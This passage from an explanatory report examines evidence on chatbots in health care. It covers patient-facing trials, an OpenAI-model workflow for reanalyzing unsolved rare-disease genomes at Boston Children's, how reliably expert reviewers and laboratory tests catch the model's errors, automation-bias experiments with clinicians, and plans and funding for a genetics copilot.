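OpenAI says its newer models are much better. According to The Decoder, the company reported that incorrect health statements had fallen by 71 percent in two months and that GPT-5.5 Instant's answers scored higher than physicians' in all five categories of its evaluation. The improvement could well be real, but OpenAI measured it by grading written answers. In the British trial, the chatbots had the right answer 95 percent of the time, and most of their users still missed it. Finding out whether users now do better would require repeating that trial with a current model, and nobody appears to have published such a study.

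John Mafi, a primary care doctor at UCLA Health, told Advisory Board that companies should test such products in controlled trials before people rely on them for serious decisions. Google has since run one, though on an easier task. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used a chatbot that led them through steps, including questions about their symptoms and a list of topics to raise. The others used a chatbot built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but given almost no instructions.

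After the conversation, 74 percent of the first group felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57 percent of the second. Clinicians who did not know the study's design also rated the guided conversations as more thorough, and they rated both chatbots highly for safety. This suggests that a chatbot can make up for some of what patients leave out if its designers make it ask questions.

The trial provides less evidence about diagnosis. Tan and colleagues told the second chatbot not to diagnose anyone, and they did not measure whether patients received better care. Both groups used a chatbot, so the results cannot show that a chatbot is better than a notepad. Survey answers came from only about half of the conversations, and all of the researchers work for Google.

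A study in The Lancet in October 2026 came closer to testing diagnosis. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Doctors followed each conversation live and received the transcript. The chatbot's suggested diagnoses matched the final diagnosis in more than half of the cases.

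The doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study took place at one hospital with no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it. Finding no dangerous conversations among 98 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about three in 100. The patients also had an appointment within days, so a doctor was going to examine them whatever the chatbot said. In that respect, the study was much more like the Boston genetics study than like home use.

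### Patients who found an answer

Some people have reached a correct diagnosis with a chatbot's help after doctors missed it. The Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished includes several with POTS, a nervous system disorder that makes the heart race when a person stands up. Sarah Diekman, a doctor who specializes in such conditions, said she has been the first to diagnose patients who had been ill for 50 years. Now people who identified POTS with a chatbot come to her within months of their first symptoms.

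Fidji Simo, who has POTS, waited about nine months for a diagnosis and believes today's tools would have shortened the wait considerably. She called herself "a textbook case". She has also used ChatGPT to analyze her whole genome sequence and to think of tests to discuss with her doctor. Simo is not a typical or neutral user, because she was OpenAI's second most senior executive until July 2026 and still advises the company.

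OpenAI's *From decades without answers to a diagnosis in weeks* (2026) describes how the company Probably Genetic uses a chatbot built on OpenAI's models to ask families about symptoms, then pays for at-home genetic testing and for counseling. One family is Betsy Minium's, whose daughter Kali had the development of a three-month-old when she was about a year old. The story is promotional, but the process is sound in principle and deals with one of the main weaknesses of home use, because the diagnosis depends on a genetic test rather than on the chatbot.

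Such stories show that a chatbot can help, but not how often. That would require knowing how many people with an undiagnosed disease asked a chatbot and what happened to all of them. Diekman sees the patients whose chatbot pointed toward her specialty, but not those it reassured or sent to the wrong specialist. With 230 million people asking health questions every week, even one success in 100,000 would produce 2,300 good stories a week.

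Only one example in To Vima's article includes the total number of users. The consulting firm ZS helped build a screening tool for myasthenia gravis, a rare neuromuscular disease, and about 20 of the 140 people who used it later reported that they had been diagnosed. That is a high proportion, but people who look for such a tool probably already have symptoms that suggest the disease, and some of the 20 might have been diagnosed without it.

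Stories of harm have the same weakness. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, retells the case of a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about avoiding chloride and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none made the same mistake, although he thought they left out important information.

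Draelos and colleagues suspect that harm is underreported, because nobody is likely to search a patient's chat history after a catastrophe. A patient who receives a diagnosis after years of illness, however, has good reason to talk about it.

Doctors who know these risks still think chatbots can be useful. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle, "I encourage patients to use these tools," because care is expensive and hard to get. He considers their advice much better than nothing and better than what "your second cousin" would say, though not a replacement for a doctor. The British trial doesn't show whether he is right, because the people without a chatbot could use the internet. But it suggests that asking a chatbot was no worse on average than searching online, which is what many people would do instead.

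Danielle Carnival, who runs the Undiagnosed Diseases Network Foundation, is more worried about the burden on patients. She told the Journal that AI could help families organize records and find specialists, but could also give them more information without a clear way forward. In her view, families carry "too much responsibility" when they have to learn about a disease quickly.

Adam Rodman, who praised the Boston study, advises against using a chatbot to decide whether something is an emergency. He recommends using one shortly before or after seeing a doctor, who can correct its mistakes. A patient whose genetic test was negative years ago could use a chatbot to prepare a question about when their data was last reanalyzed. The Boston results are a good reason to ask, and asking does not require trusting a chatbot's diagnosis.

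## How well does expert review catch the model's mistakes?

Expert review probably stopped nearly all of the model's wrong suggestions before they reached a family, but nobody knows how many correct ones it also stopped. Wrong suggestions that passed review still had to go through a laboratory test, but nobody rechecked the suggestions that reviewers rejected. Nearly every response to the study relies on the assurance that humans review the model's output, yet experiments show that doctors can trust an AI's advice too much or too little.

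### Which mistakes did the team see?

One mistake was to rely on variants at positions the sequencer had read only a few times. If a person has a variant on one of two chromosome copies, about half of the readings should show it. One misread letter in 40 readings is obviously noise, but in four readings it is a quarter of the evidence and can look like a variant.

The warnings in the prompt covered this and other recurring mistakes, but Suyash Shringarpure did not list the others at OpenAI's event. He also did not say what share of answers were correct before the team added the warnings, so it is unclear how much they helped.

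Such warnings can also hide real findings. In the early psychosis case, the evidence for the 22q11.2 deletion was a run of poor-quality calls, and applying the rule strictly would have meant discarding them.

OpenAI also warns that language models can misread context or produce plausible explanations that fail on closer inspection. It gives no examples or count from the study. A filtered table still contains variants in 500 to 1,000 genes, and many genetic diseases share symptoms such as muscle weakness or delayed development, so some of those genes will fit almost any patient by coincidence. A report usually named two to six possible variants, and most patients with a genetic disease have one cause, so most of the model's arguments must have been for the wrong variant.

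A model can also give different answers to the same question. Samuel Aronson and colleagues tested generative AI for finding papers that help geneticists interpret variants. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI “Drift” and “Nondeterminism” Inconsistencies Are Important Considerations in Healthcare Applications* describes their concern that results vary from run to run and change over time. A reviewer who reads one report cannot tell whether another run would have named a different gene. The Boston researchers ran the solved cases twice, but OpenAI does not say whether they did the same with the 376 unsolved ones.

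The study's checks were much better suited to some of these mistakes than to others:

| Mistake | Main check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A sequencing error looks like a variant | Warnings in the prompt, then laboratory confirmation | A real variant with weak data may be lost |
| The report argues well for the wrong gene | Two reviewers using the ACMG/AMP criteria | The same argument may persuade both |
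| The variant is harmful but does not explain the illness | Comparison with the patient's symptoms | Specialists may know of very few similar patients |
| The report leaves out the right variant | None | The case stays unsolved |
| The reviewers reject the right variant | Discussion between reviewers | The case stays unsolved |

### What the confidence scores can and cannot do

On the solved cases, the model's minimum confidence scores averaged 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for the others. The minimum is presumably the lower of the scores from each case's two runs, which is a sensible choice because it reflects low confidence in either run.

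The averages are far apart, but they do not show how much the two groups' scores overlap. If two-thirds of the wrong answers scored 18 and the other third scored 90, their average would be 42, and reviewers could not use the score to tell that third from correct answers. The lower average is probably also based on few cases, since only 15 of the 108 cases in the two largest test sets failed to produce the right answer in both runs.

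Even an uncalibrated score can help people decide what to read first. OpenAI says that reviewers used the scores to focus on the most promising candidates, but that the team did not accept them as evidence.

A score could sway a reviewer by affecting how long they search for evidence. Suppose the model proposes a variant of uncertain significance in a gene that the reviewer does not know well. If the score is 90, the reviewer may spend an hour searching for another patient with the same variant, find one and raise the grade. If the score is 30, the reviewer may stop after five minutes and leave the variant as uncertain. Both decisions follow the criteria, but the score has changed the result. A second reviewer who sees the same score and argument is only a partial safeguard.

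A high score alone is unlikely to have produced any of the 18 diagnoses, because each variant still needed enough evidence for one of the top two grades. The greater risk is that reviewers paid too little attention to a correct answer with a low score.

### What laboratory confirmation proves

A laboratory can confirm that a patient has a variant, but that does not prove that the variant made the patient ill. Alan Beggs gave an example at the OpenAI event, although he was making a different point. His center had sequenced a sick child's DNA and found a variant that raises the risk of breast cancer. The child had inherited it from the mother, a nurse, who then understood why her own mother, her sister and an aunt had all had the disease. The finding was real and important for the family, but it did not explain the child's illness.

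A high ACMG/AMP grade means there is good evidence linking the variant to a disease, which brings the team closer to a diagnosis. Specialists must still decide whether the patient has that disease. For example, many people carry one pathogenic variant for a recessive condition but never develop it because their other copy of the gene works.

Experts can also attribute a disease to a variant whose grade is uncertain. *Diagnostic utility of exome sequencing followed by research reanalysis* covers 102 patients with brain malformations. In two of them, the team found variants that it could grade only as uncertain, which the Boston standard would have excluded. The team concluded from the symptoms that these variants caused or contributed to the disease.

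Some of the Boston findings also depended on this kind of judgment. Like Kyra Benton's variant in *HSPB8*, a damaging variant in *CDK13* in the neuromuscular group did not perfectly match the gene's best-known disorder. An imperfect match does not make a diagnosis wrong, since the disorder may be broader than doctors thought. But a second gene may instead explain some of the symptoms, as it did in the patient with variants in both *LAMA2* and *FOXP1*. Laboratory confirmation that one variant is present cannot show which explanation is right.

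The team was stricter about the vitiligo lead and did not count it as a diagnosis. The patient's version of the protein encoded by *S1PR1* is missing 11 amino acids. The model proposed in detail how this might reduce pigment and keep immune cells in the skin.

### How much work did the reviewers have?

The researchers did not measure the workload, so the estimate of roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates, or about 40 to 125 per diagnosis, is only an illustration. Review time depends on how quickly reviewers can dismiss a bad candidate. In Solve-RD's systematic search, specialists took 43 minutes to review about nine variants, or a little under five minutes each. At that speed, two reviewers in Boston would have needed about 120 to 360 hours in total, or 7 to 20 hours per diagnosis. If each spent half an hour per candidate, they would have needed 750 to 2,250 hours in total, or about 40 to 125 hours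 per diagnosis. Brownstein sometimes spends several hours on a variant before rejecting it, so the longer estimate is not absurd, though reviewers can save time by rejecting several candidates for the same reason.

Searches that don't use language models can also return many false leads. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* describes a search that returned about 53 variants for each solved case, which is within the range estimated for Boston. But the Solve-RD program returned rare variants already known to be pathogenic, and a panel of experts could judge them in bulk. A language model's report may take longer to check because reviewers have to read its argument and the papers it cites.

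The reviewers' skill is also hard to judge because so few candidates are correct. If the estimate is right, a reviewer who rejected every candidate without reading it would be correct about 98 or 99 percent of the time but would diagnose nobody. A hospital needs to know how many of the correct candidates its reviewers recognize.

### A missed diagnosis leaves no trace

If the reviewers had wrongly rejected five correct candidates, the published result would still be 18 diagnoses in 376 cases, with those five patients among the 358 whose cases remain unsolved. No laboratory would test the rejected variants, and the families would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

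The solved cases allow a rough estimate of how many diagnoses the model itself missed. In the two largest test sets, it gave the right answer in both runs in 93 of 108 cases, or 86 percent. If it found the same share of the answers available in the unsolved cases, and the reviewers recognized all of them, it would have missed about three diagnoses in addition to the 18 it found. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers had tuned the prompt on solved cases and the unsolved ones were likely to be harder. The estimate also leaves out correct answers that the reviewers rejected.

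Only another reanalysis can reveal such mistakes. In *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination*, reanalysis found variants in 25 patients that the original data processing had missed.

### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Aranzazu Viñas told Spichak that AI errors may be especially hard to detect in rare diseases. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Viñas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested how doctors respond when an AI misleads them. They asked physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians could have noticed this, because after each treatment decision they learned whether the patient had recovered.

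In an experiment with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent recovered without it, whatever their label. In another experiment, with 118 physicians, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
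|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after seeing 60 results. In the experiment with the useless drug, they also thought the drug worked. In the other experiment, the researchers asked about attitudes to AI, and physicians who were less positive about AI were not significantly less influenced by the labels.

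These results are a warning about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, but the experiment does not closely resemble genetic review. The physicians had no medical history to examine and knew nothing about the invented disease. They had little reason to suspect the labels, and Viñas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could have been reasonable given such uncertainty. The experiment also did not compare the AI's labels with labels from a human. An earlier experiment with members of the public produced the same pattern without describing the labels as coming from an AI, so part of the effect may come from any official-looking classification.

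One part of the experiments does resemble the Boston workflow. The physicians treated "highly sensitive" patients more often and therefore saw more recoveries among them, which seemed to support the label. If geneticists order tests mainly for high-scoring candidates, they will find most diagnoses there, and the scores will look more reliable than they are.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases after a 20-hour course on AI. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the chatbot, and the group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial was small, but it suggests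 that a course on AI and the freedom to ignore the chatbot are not enough to protect doctors from its errors.

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

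Brownstein and Beggs are very experienced, though not with every disease. When the model proposes a gene that neither knows, their general training still helps them judge the evidence, but they may not notice if an important paper is missing.

The Boston workflow also asks the model for an explanation. This gives reviewers specific statements to check, which a bare ranking does not, but it can also persuade them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI skin-disease tool that explained its reasoning. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the tool more, whether it was right or wrong. Clinical training greatly reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

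### Doctors can also trust AI too little

In the mammogram experiment, 70 percent of the later suggestions were correct, compared with perhaps one or two in 100 in Boston. Reviewers who reject so many wrong candidates are unlikely to believe everything the model writes, and the greater risk may be that they stop reading carefully.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described clinicians relying too heavily on AI or showing related biases. Others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or had little trust in the system. In some of these, trust collapsed after people saw the AI make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected.

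The Boston reviewers had reasons both to trust the model and to doubt it. They had watched it succeed on most of the solved cases, which could have built trust much as the first 10 mammograms did. They then moved to unsolved cases, where nearly all its suggestions were wrong. The published results don't show which experience affected them more.

Doctors may still be better off with AI despite automation bias. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested students and qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-ray images. Wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 percent among students and 4.3 percent among radiographers. Yet the feedback's overall effect was positive in both groups, even though the AI performed poorly.

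### The solved case that the clinicians had got wrong

During development, the team gave the model 20 solved cases, and it appeared to get 19 right. "We were wrong," Brownstein told Spichak about the remaining case. When the clinicians examined it, they found that the patient had two genetic conditions. The model had identified both, but the clinicians had diagnosed only one.

She described this as the moment when the team knew the model was ready. It shows how a model can help experts who have stopped looking because they already have an answer. The recorded diagnosis is also not always right, so a test on solved cases can count a correct answer as a mistake.

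But the clinicians found their error because the model disagreed with a known diagnosis, which prompted them to look again. The unsolved cases have no known diagnosis to prompt a second look. Brownstein also did not say whether anyone re-examined the 19 cases where the model and the record agreed, and if both had missed a second condition in one of those, it would have gone unnoticed.

### Microsoft's study in Science

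The strongest recent evidence against assuming that doctors have better judgment than AI comes from Microsoft. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

박 (2026) reports in the South Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO was right on 83 percent of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians were right on 36 percent when they could use textbooks and internet searches, and on 22 percent when they could not. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

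The physicians were generalists working alone, while specialists or teams would normally handle cases like the journal's. The Boston reviewers were specialists working in their own field, so the 36 percent does not estimate how well they would do. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

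The most important difference for genetic review is that the simulated cases had known answers. When a system is right 83 percent of the time, a doctor who disagrees with it should usually reconsider. In the Boston study, the reports on about 95 percent of the unsolved cases did not lead to a diagnosis, so a geneticist who rejected a candidate was usually right. Microsoft's physicians worked on the cases themselves instead of reviewing the system's answers, so the study did not measure how well doctors detect an AI's errors.

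Human review may not always improve an AI's output. As models get better, the human will be wrong in a growing share of disagreements. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, says that much of the improvement in Microsoft's system came from stronger underlying models and that the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, both newer than o3. A newer model might give the Boston reviewers fewer bad candidates, and a careless rejection would then be more likely to leave a patient without a diagnosis.

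The Boston team could measure its reviewers' accuracy by mixing solved cases among the unsolved ones without telling the reviewers which were which. It could then count how many correct variants they recognized and how many wrong ones they accepted. Half of the reviewers could work without the confidence scores, to show whether the scores change their decisions. Viñas and colleagues mention another design, in which doctors must record an opinion before seeing the AI's. In genetics, that would lose much of the time the model is supposed to save, so it may be practical only for a sample of cases.

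## What is planned to reach more patients and hospitals?

The Manton Center has a grant to build a genetics copilot, a low-cost tool that would let other hospitals reanalyze their own cases. As of early December 2026, neither the center nor OpenAI appears to have announced a release date, a pilot site or a partner hospital. The studies that would show whether the method works elsewhere are still proposals, and nobody has tested the most ambitious features.

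The details come mainly from the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, published before June 15, 2026, and from OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the recording of the July discussion with Catherine Brownstein, Alan Beggs and Suyash Shringarpure.

| Plan | Status | Date of the statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to the Manton Center | Funded | Before June 15, 2026 | OpenAI Foundation |
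| Genetics copilot for other hospitals | In development | July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Regular reruns of old cases | Intended use of the copilot | July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Studies at several hospitals against standard practice | Proposed | June 18, 2026 | OpenAI |
| Further validation by Boston Children's | Under consideration | August 27, 2026 | Spichak |
| Alerts when a new paper bears on a case | Hoped for | July 2026 | OpenAI |
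| Whole medical records and genomes as input | Hoped for, untested | July 2026 | OpenAI |

### Who is paying, and how much?

The OpenAI Foundation launched its People-First AI Fund in September 2025 with $50 million for nonprofits. In December it gave $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organizations. The Manton Center was one of six organizations that shared the remaining $9.5 million. An equal split would be about $1.6 million each, but the Foundation has not published the individual amounts or the length and conditions of the Manton Center's grant.

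TechBriefly wrote that the Boston collaboration had received a much larger sum, $50 million, and Dataconomy wrote that OpenAI had committed that amount to the hospital's AI work. Both probably misread the budget of NextGenAI, a consortium of 15 research institutions that OpenAI launched on March 4, 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the $50 million was for the whole consortium, which includes Harvard, MIT and Oxford, and covered research grants, computing and access to OpenAI's models. An equal share for Boston Children's would be about $3.3 million, some of it in computing credits.

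Brownstein received one of the NextGenAI grants. That month, a few weeks before OpenAI released o3, she told The Harvard Crimson that she was working with an OpenAI engineer and already had potential diagnoses for "a handful of individuals". OpenAI therefore helped fund the research, and the Foundation is funding the tool.

Two other sums of $50 million make the confusion more likely. They are the People-First AI Fund's original budget and the new money that the OpenAI Foundation promised the fund for 2026 in *Committing to communities*. The hospital did not receive the whole of either sum.

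The Foundation could afford to give far more. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that the Foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and to reducing the risks of AI, without saying how quickly it would spend the money. It has not publicly promised any of that money to the copilot beyond the existing grant.

### How separate is the Foundation from the company?

At the July event, Brownstein said that the center had received a grant "from OpenAI". The host, Chris Nicholson of OpenAI, later clarified that the money came from the Foundation, and Brownstein agreed.

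The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group are separate legal bodies with close ties. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, the business that makes ChatGPT. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. When OpenAI announced this structure in October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors were also to sit on the company's board, including chief executive Sam Altman. One of the seven was due to leave the company's board within a year. The Foundation also held 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion.

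The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes the two as "deeply intertwined" and reports that more than 60 organizations have joined the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. Its members worry about whether OpenAI's charitable assets will continue to serve the public.

The practical concern with the copilot is that the Foundation gains if hospitals become paying customers of the company. The Foundation describes the tool as "platform-agnostic", meaning it should also work with other companies' models, which reduces this concern. A hospital could then choose a cheaper model or one that runs on its own computers.

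Switching models would take some work, however, because the team added warnings to the prompt after seeing o3's mistakes, and another model may make different ones. A hospital would have to test each new model on solved cases before relying on it. The published results cover only an OpenAI model.

### Who can use the method now?

Patients outside Boston can't yet get this analysis at their own hospital. "You would still have to come to us right now," Brownstein said in July, adding that this shouldn't be the case. The team still had to build a secure way for others to upload genetic data and run the analysis.

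Patients can call or email the Manton Center themselves, without a doctor's referral. Brownstein considers this important because she has seen medical teams keep members of her own family from taking part in research. By 2020, the center had enrolled more than 2,000 families from all 50 US states and 53 countries in its gene discovery program.

But self-referral is a way into a research program, and the center has not promised to examine new cases by a certain time or to use the language model on every one. Self-referral also favors families who have heard of the center and have time to collect old test results. The Foundation lists reducing inequities among the copilot's aims, and bringing the analysis to other hospitals would do more to reduce them than inviting people to write to the center.

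Brownstein described the intended user as a clinician or researcher who knows how to analyze a genome but has no time to start again after a negative result. Many genetics departments fit that description, but a small hospital with no geneticist does not. She also said that patients shouldn't have to go to a major medical center to have every variant properly examined. A copilot could do some of the searching for a small hospital, but someone qualified, perhaps at another hospital, would still have to judge the results.

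It is unclear how much of the copilot already exists. In May 2026, OpenAI credited a "co-pilot geneticist" at Boston Children's with more than 40 diagnoses. The new tool may be a version of that system for use elsewhere, but neither the company nor the hospital has explained how the two tools are related.

### How would the service work?

A hospital would store each unsolved case in the form the model needs. The copilot would rerun the case periodically, and a specialist would review any promising results. Brownstein expects frequent, inexpensive reruns to produce many more diagnoses.

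The reruns would create too much reading if specialists had to start over each time. The Manton Center has roughly 2,000 undiagnosed families, so at two to six candidates per case, each round would produce 4,000 to 12,000 candidates. If two reviewers each spent a little under five minutes on every candidate, the pace of Solve-RD's specialists, one round would take about 640 to 1,900 hours, or up to roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

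The copilot would therefore have to keep a record of what reviewers had already rejected and show them only what had changed. This is harder with a language model than with software that follows fixed rules, because the model may give a different gene on a second run even if nobody has published anything new. A useful report would have to identify the new evidence, such as a paper or a revised ClinVar entry, so reviewers could tell a discovery from a random change in the answer.

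In Shringarpure's version of the service, when a new paper appears, the model would assess whether it is relevant to a stored case and, if confident, email or notify the researcher. Beggs imagines AI agents doing this in the background.

Part of rechecking cases needs little AI. OMIM, the catalogue of genetic diseases, adds roughly five new gene-disease links each week. An ordinary program could search all the stored tables for rare variants in those genes and pass only the matching cases to the model. The model would be more useful for papers that have not led to a database entry or that describe unusual symptoms of a known disease. Talos already rechecks cases every month against curated databases, so the copilot would have to offer something Talos doesn't to justify its extra cost.

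Shringarpure also hopes to stop preparing the data by hand. In future, he said, a hospital might give the model a patient's full medical record, including laboratory tests and scans, along with the whole genome file.

This could recover information that the filters remove. A doctor's note may describe a symptom more precisely than any code, and the full file may contain evidence of a variant missing from the shortened table. But it would also give the model far more data that it could misread. Beggs's estimate of 500,000 rows with 20 to 30 columns means 10 to 15 million values for one genome, not counting the medical record. The model would probably have to run filtering software itself, and reviewers would need to check what it had filtered out. Shringarpure said, "We haven't benchmarked that."

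### What studies have the researchers proposed?

In its account of the Boston study, OpenAI calls for prospective studies at several centers. In a prospective study, researchers write the plan first and then follow cases as they unfold, so they can record how long each step takes and what happens to the patient afterward. OpenAI does not specify the hospitals, the start date or the number of patients. In August, Spichak reported that Boston Children's was looking toward further validation with similar measurements, also without a date.

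The simplest design would randomly assign patients to reanalysis with a language model or to standard practice. OpenAI lists six outcomes, and the right-hand column gives a possible way to measure each one.

| Outcome | A possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield | Confirmed diagnoses per 100 cases |
| Time to a candidate | Days until reviewers find a variant worth testing |
| Clinician effort | Hours of specialist work, including preparing the data |
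| False-positive burden | Wrong candidates reviewed for each confirmed diagnosis |
| Cost | Spending on computing, staff and laboratory tests |
| Effects on care | Changes in treatment, monitoring or family planning |

These would fill most of the gaps in the Boston study. The list doesn't include how often reviewers reject a correct suggestion, which a trial could measure by giving them some solved cases without telling them those cases are solved.

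The trial's outcome would depend heavily on what "standard practice" means. Many hospitals reanalyze a negative genetic test only if someone asks. Almost any organized reanalysis would find more diagnoses, so a trial with this comparison would confirm earlier programs' finding that reanalysis is worthwhile. A third arm using current software, such as Talos or Exomiser, would show whether the language model adds anything beyond those tools.

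It would also need many patients, because diagnoses are rare in these groups. Suppose reanalysis solves 5 percent of cases with the model and 3 percent with older software. By the usual calculation, researchers would need about 1,500 patients in each of those two arms to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The total of 3,000 is more than the Manton Center's whole backlog, which is a good reason to involve several hospitals.

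A cheaper study would use both methods on every case, with separate reviewers who do not see each other's results. If the methods mostly find the same diagnoses, about 600 cases could be enough to detect the same difference in yield. The study could not compare the methods' effects on care, since each patient would benefit from both. It would still be a sensible first step, and researchers could begin with cases they already have.

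OpenAI also recommends that researchers keep numbered versions of the prompt, because a small change in wording can change the answers. It advises them to check that the papers the model cites exist and support its argument, keep a log of what the model did, and calibrate its confidence scores.

A US government program called RAPID may provide a common test of AI tools for rare diseases. ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, will spend up to $98.5 million on the program over four and a half years. A team at the University of North Carolina will combine clinical, genetic and patient-reported data on thousands of diseases. Sage Bionetworks, a nonprofit research organization, will build a platform where researchers can compare AI tools under the same rules. RAPID will also run open competitions for groups outside the program.

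OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon Web Services have pledged computing credits and engineering help to RAPID. The Manton Center leads none of the four funded teams, and ARPA-H has not announced that it will test the copilot. Comparing tools on the same cases would still be more informative than each developer's results on its own patients, as long as the developers cannot see the answers.

### How many families in Boston could get an answer?

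If the study's yield held for the center's roughly 2,000 undiagnosed families, it would produce about 96 diagnoses, or about 58 excluding rediscoveries. Both figures could easily be wrong because these families' cases may differ from those in the study.

| Assumption | Diagnoses |
|---|---|
| 2,000 families, all 18 diagnoses count | 96 |
| 2,000 families, rediscoveries do not count | 58 |
| 2,000 families, yield of the study without its sudden-death group | 182 |
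| 1,642 families, after removing the 358 cases the study left unsolved | 79 |

The number of diagnoses could vary widely by chance alone. Among 2,000 families, the confidence interval around 4.8 percent corresponds to 58–150 diagnoses, and the interval around 2.9 percent corresponds to 30–104.

The mix of diseases could matter even more. The table's figure of 182 assumes a yield of about 9 percent, which is possible if few of the remaining families belong to the sudden-death group, where the yield was low. But the center may have chosen the study's other cases because they had good data, such as DNA from both parents, and older cases without such data would probably be harder to solve.

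Some of the 2,000 families may already have been in the study. If all 358 unsolved cases are part of the backlog, only 1,642 families have not gone through the workflow. Rerunning those 358 cases with a newer model could still produce a few diagnoses, but the first search found the easiest ones.

Even if the estimate is correct, it applies only to the first round. Reruns need new knowledge, a better model or better data to find more diagnoses, and with Talos the first pass produced 92 percent of the diagnoses. A hospital that budgeted for 96 diagnoses every year would fall far short in the second year.

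Even the lower figure of 58 is a substantial number of families for one research center. More than 1,900 families would still have no answer, and for many of them the next step may be a different kind of sequencing or the discovery of a new disease gene.

### From a diagnosis to a discovery

The vitiligo lead is an attempt at such a discovery. Most reanalyses look for a harmful variant in a gene already linked to the patient's disease. For the patient with vitiligo, the model proposed *S1PR1*, a gene with no established role in the condition. Beggs called this the next step for AI because the model combined existing information into a hypothesis about something "we don't already know".

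The gene contains the instructions for a cell-surface receptor that receives chemical signals and helps immune cells move around the body. Vitiligo is an immune disease, so a damaged version of this receptor is a plausible cause. According to OpenAI, the model's explanation was that the patient's 11 missing amino acids could affect the skin by changing the receptor's shape and signaling.

Plausibility is weak evidence here because a model with broad knowledge of the literature can propose a pathway between many genes and many diseases. Vitiligo is also common enough that someone could have it and a rare variant by coincidence. This patient also has high blood pressure in the lungs and transposition of the great vessels, in which the two main arteries leaving the heart are switched. The published explanation covers only the skin, so even if it is right, *S1PR1* may not account for the other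 two conditions.

Brownstein wrote to the scientist who had cloned the gene, who invited her to meet him. By late August, the center was researching whether the variant causes the condition. Brownstein told Spichak she hopes the work could lead to a new treatment, though that would take several more steps.

The team has not published its experiments. The most helpful evidence would be laboratory work showing that the shortened receptor behaves as the model predicted, and more unrelated patients with damaging *S1PR1* variants and similar symptoms. Several such patients would be hard to explain as coincidence. The center already looks for them through Matchmaker Exchange, a network where researchers with an unexplained case can find others studying the same gene.

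The Manton Center has made discoveries of this kind before without a language model. It led a study that linked rare variants in the gene *EIF4A2* to a disorder with intellectual disability, weak muscle tone and epilepsy, and another that described a new disease caused by variants in *CLCN3*. So the model would suggest where to look, and specialists would still have to do the slow work of following up.

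If the link is confirmed, any hospital with an unsolved case involving a damaging variant in *S1PR1* would have a reason to reopen it, and a regular rerun could find those cases automatically. Brownstein said the center is investigating many more leads from the model. She did not say how many had already failed, a number that would help other laboratories decide how much time to spend on leads like these.

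### Finding patients who have never had a test

The Boston method can help only people who have already had their DNA sequenced. ThinkRare, the program that led to Antony's diagnosis, looks for children before anyone has referred them for genetic testing. The Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO) in Ottawa developed it.

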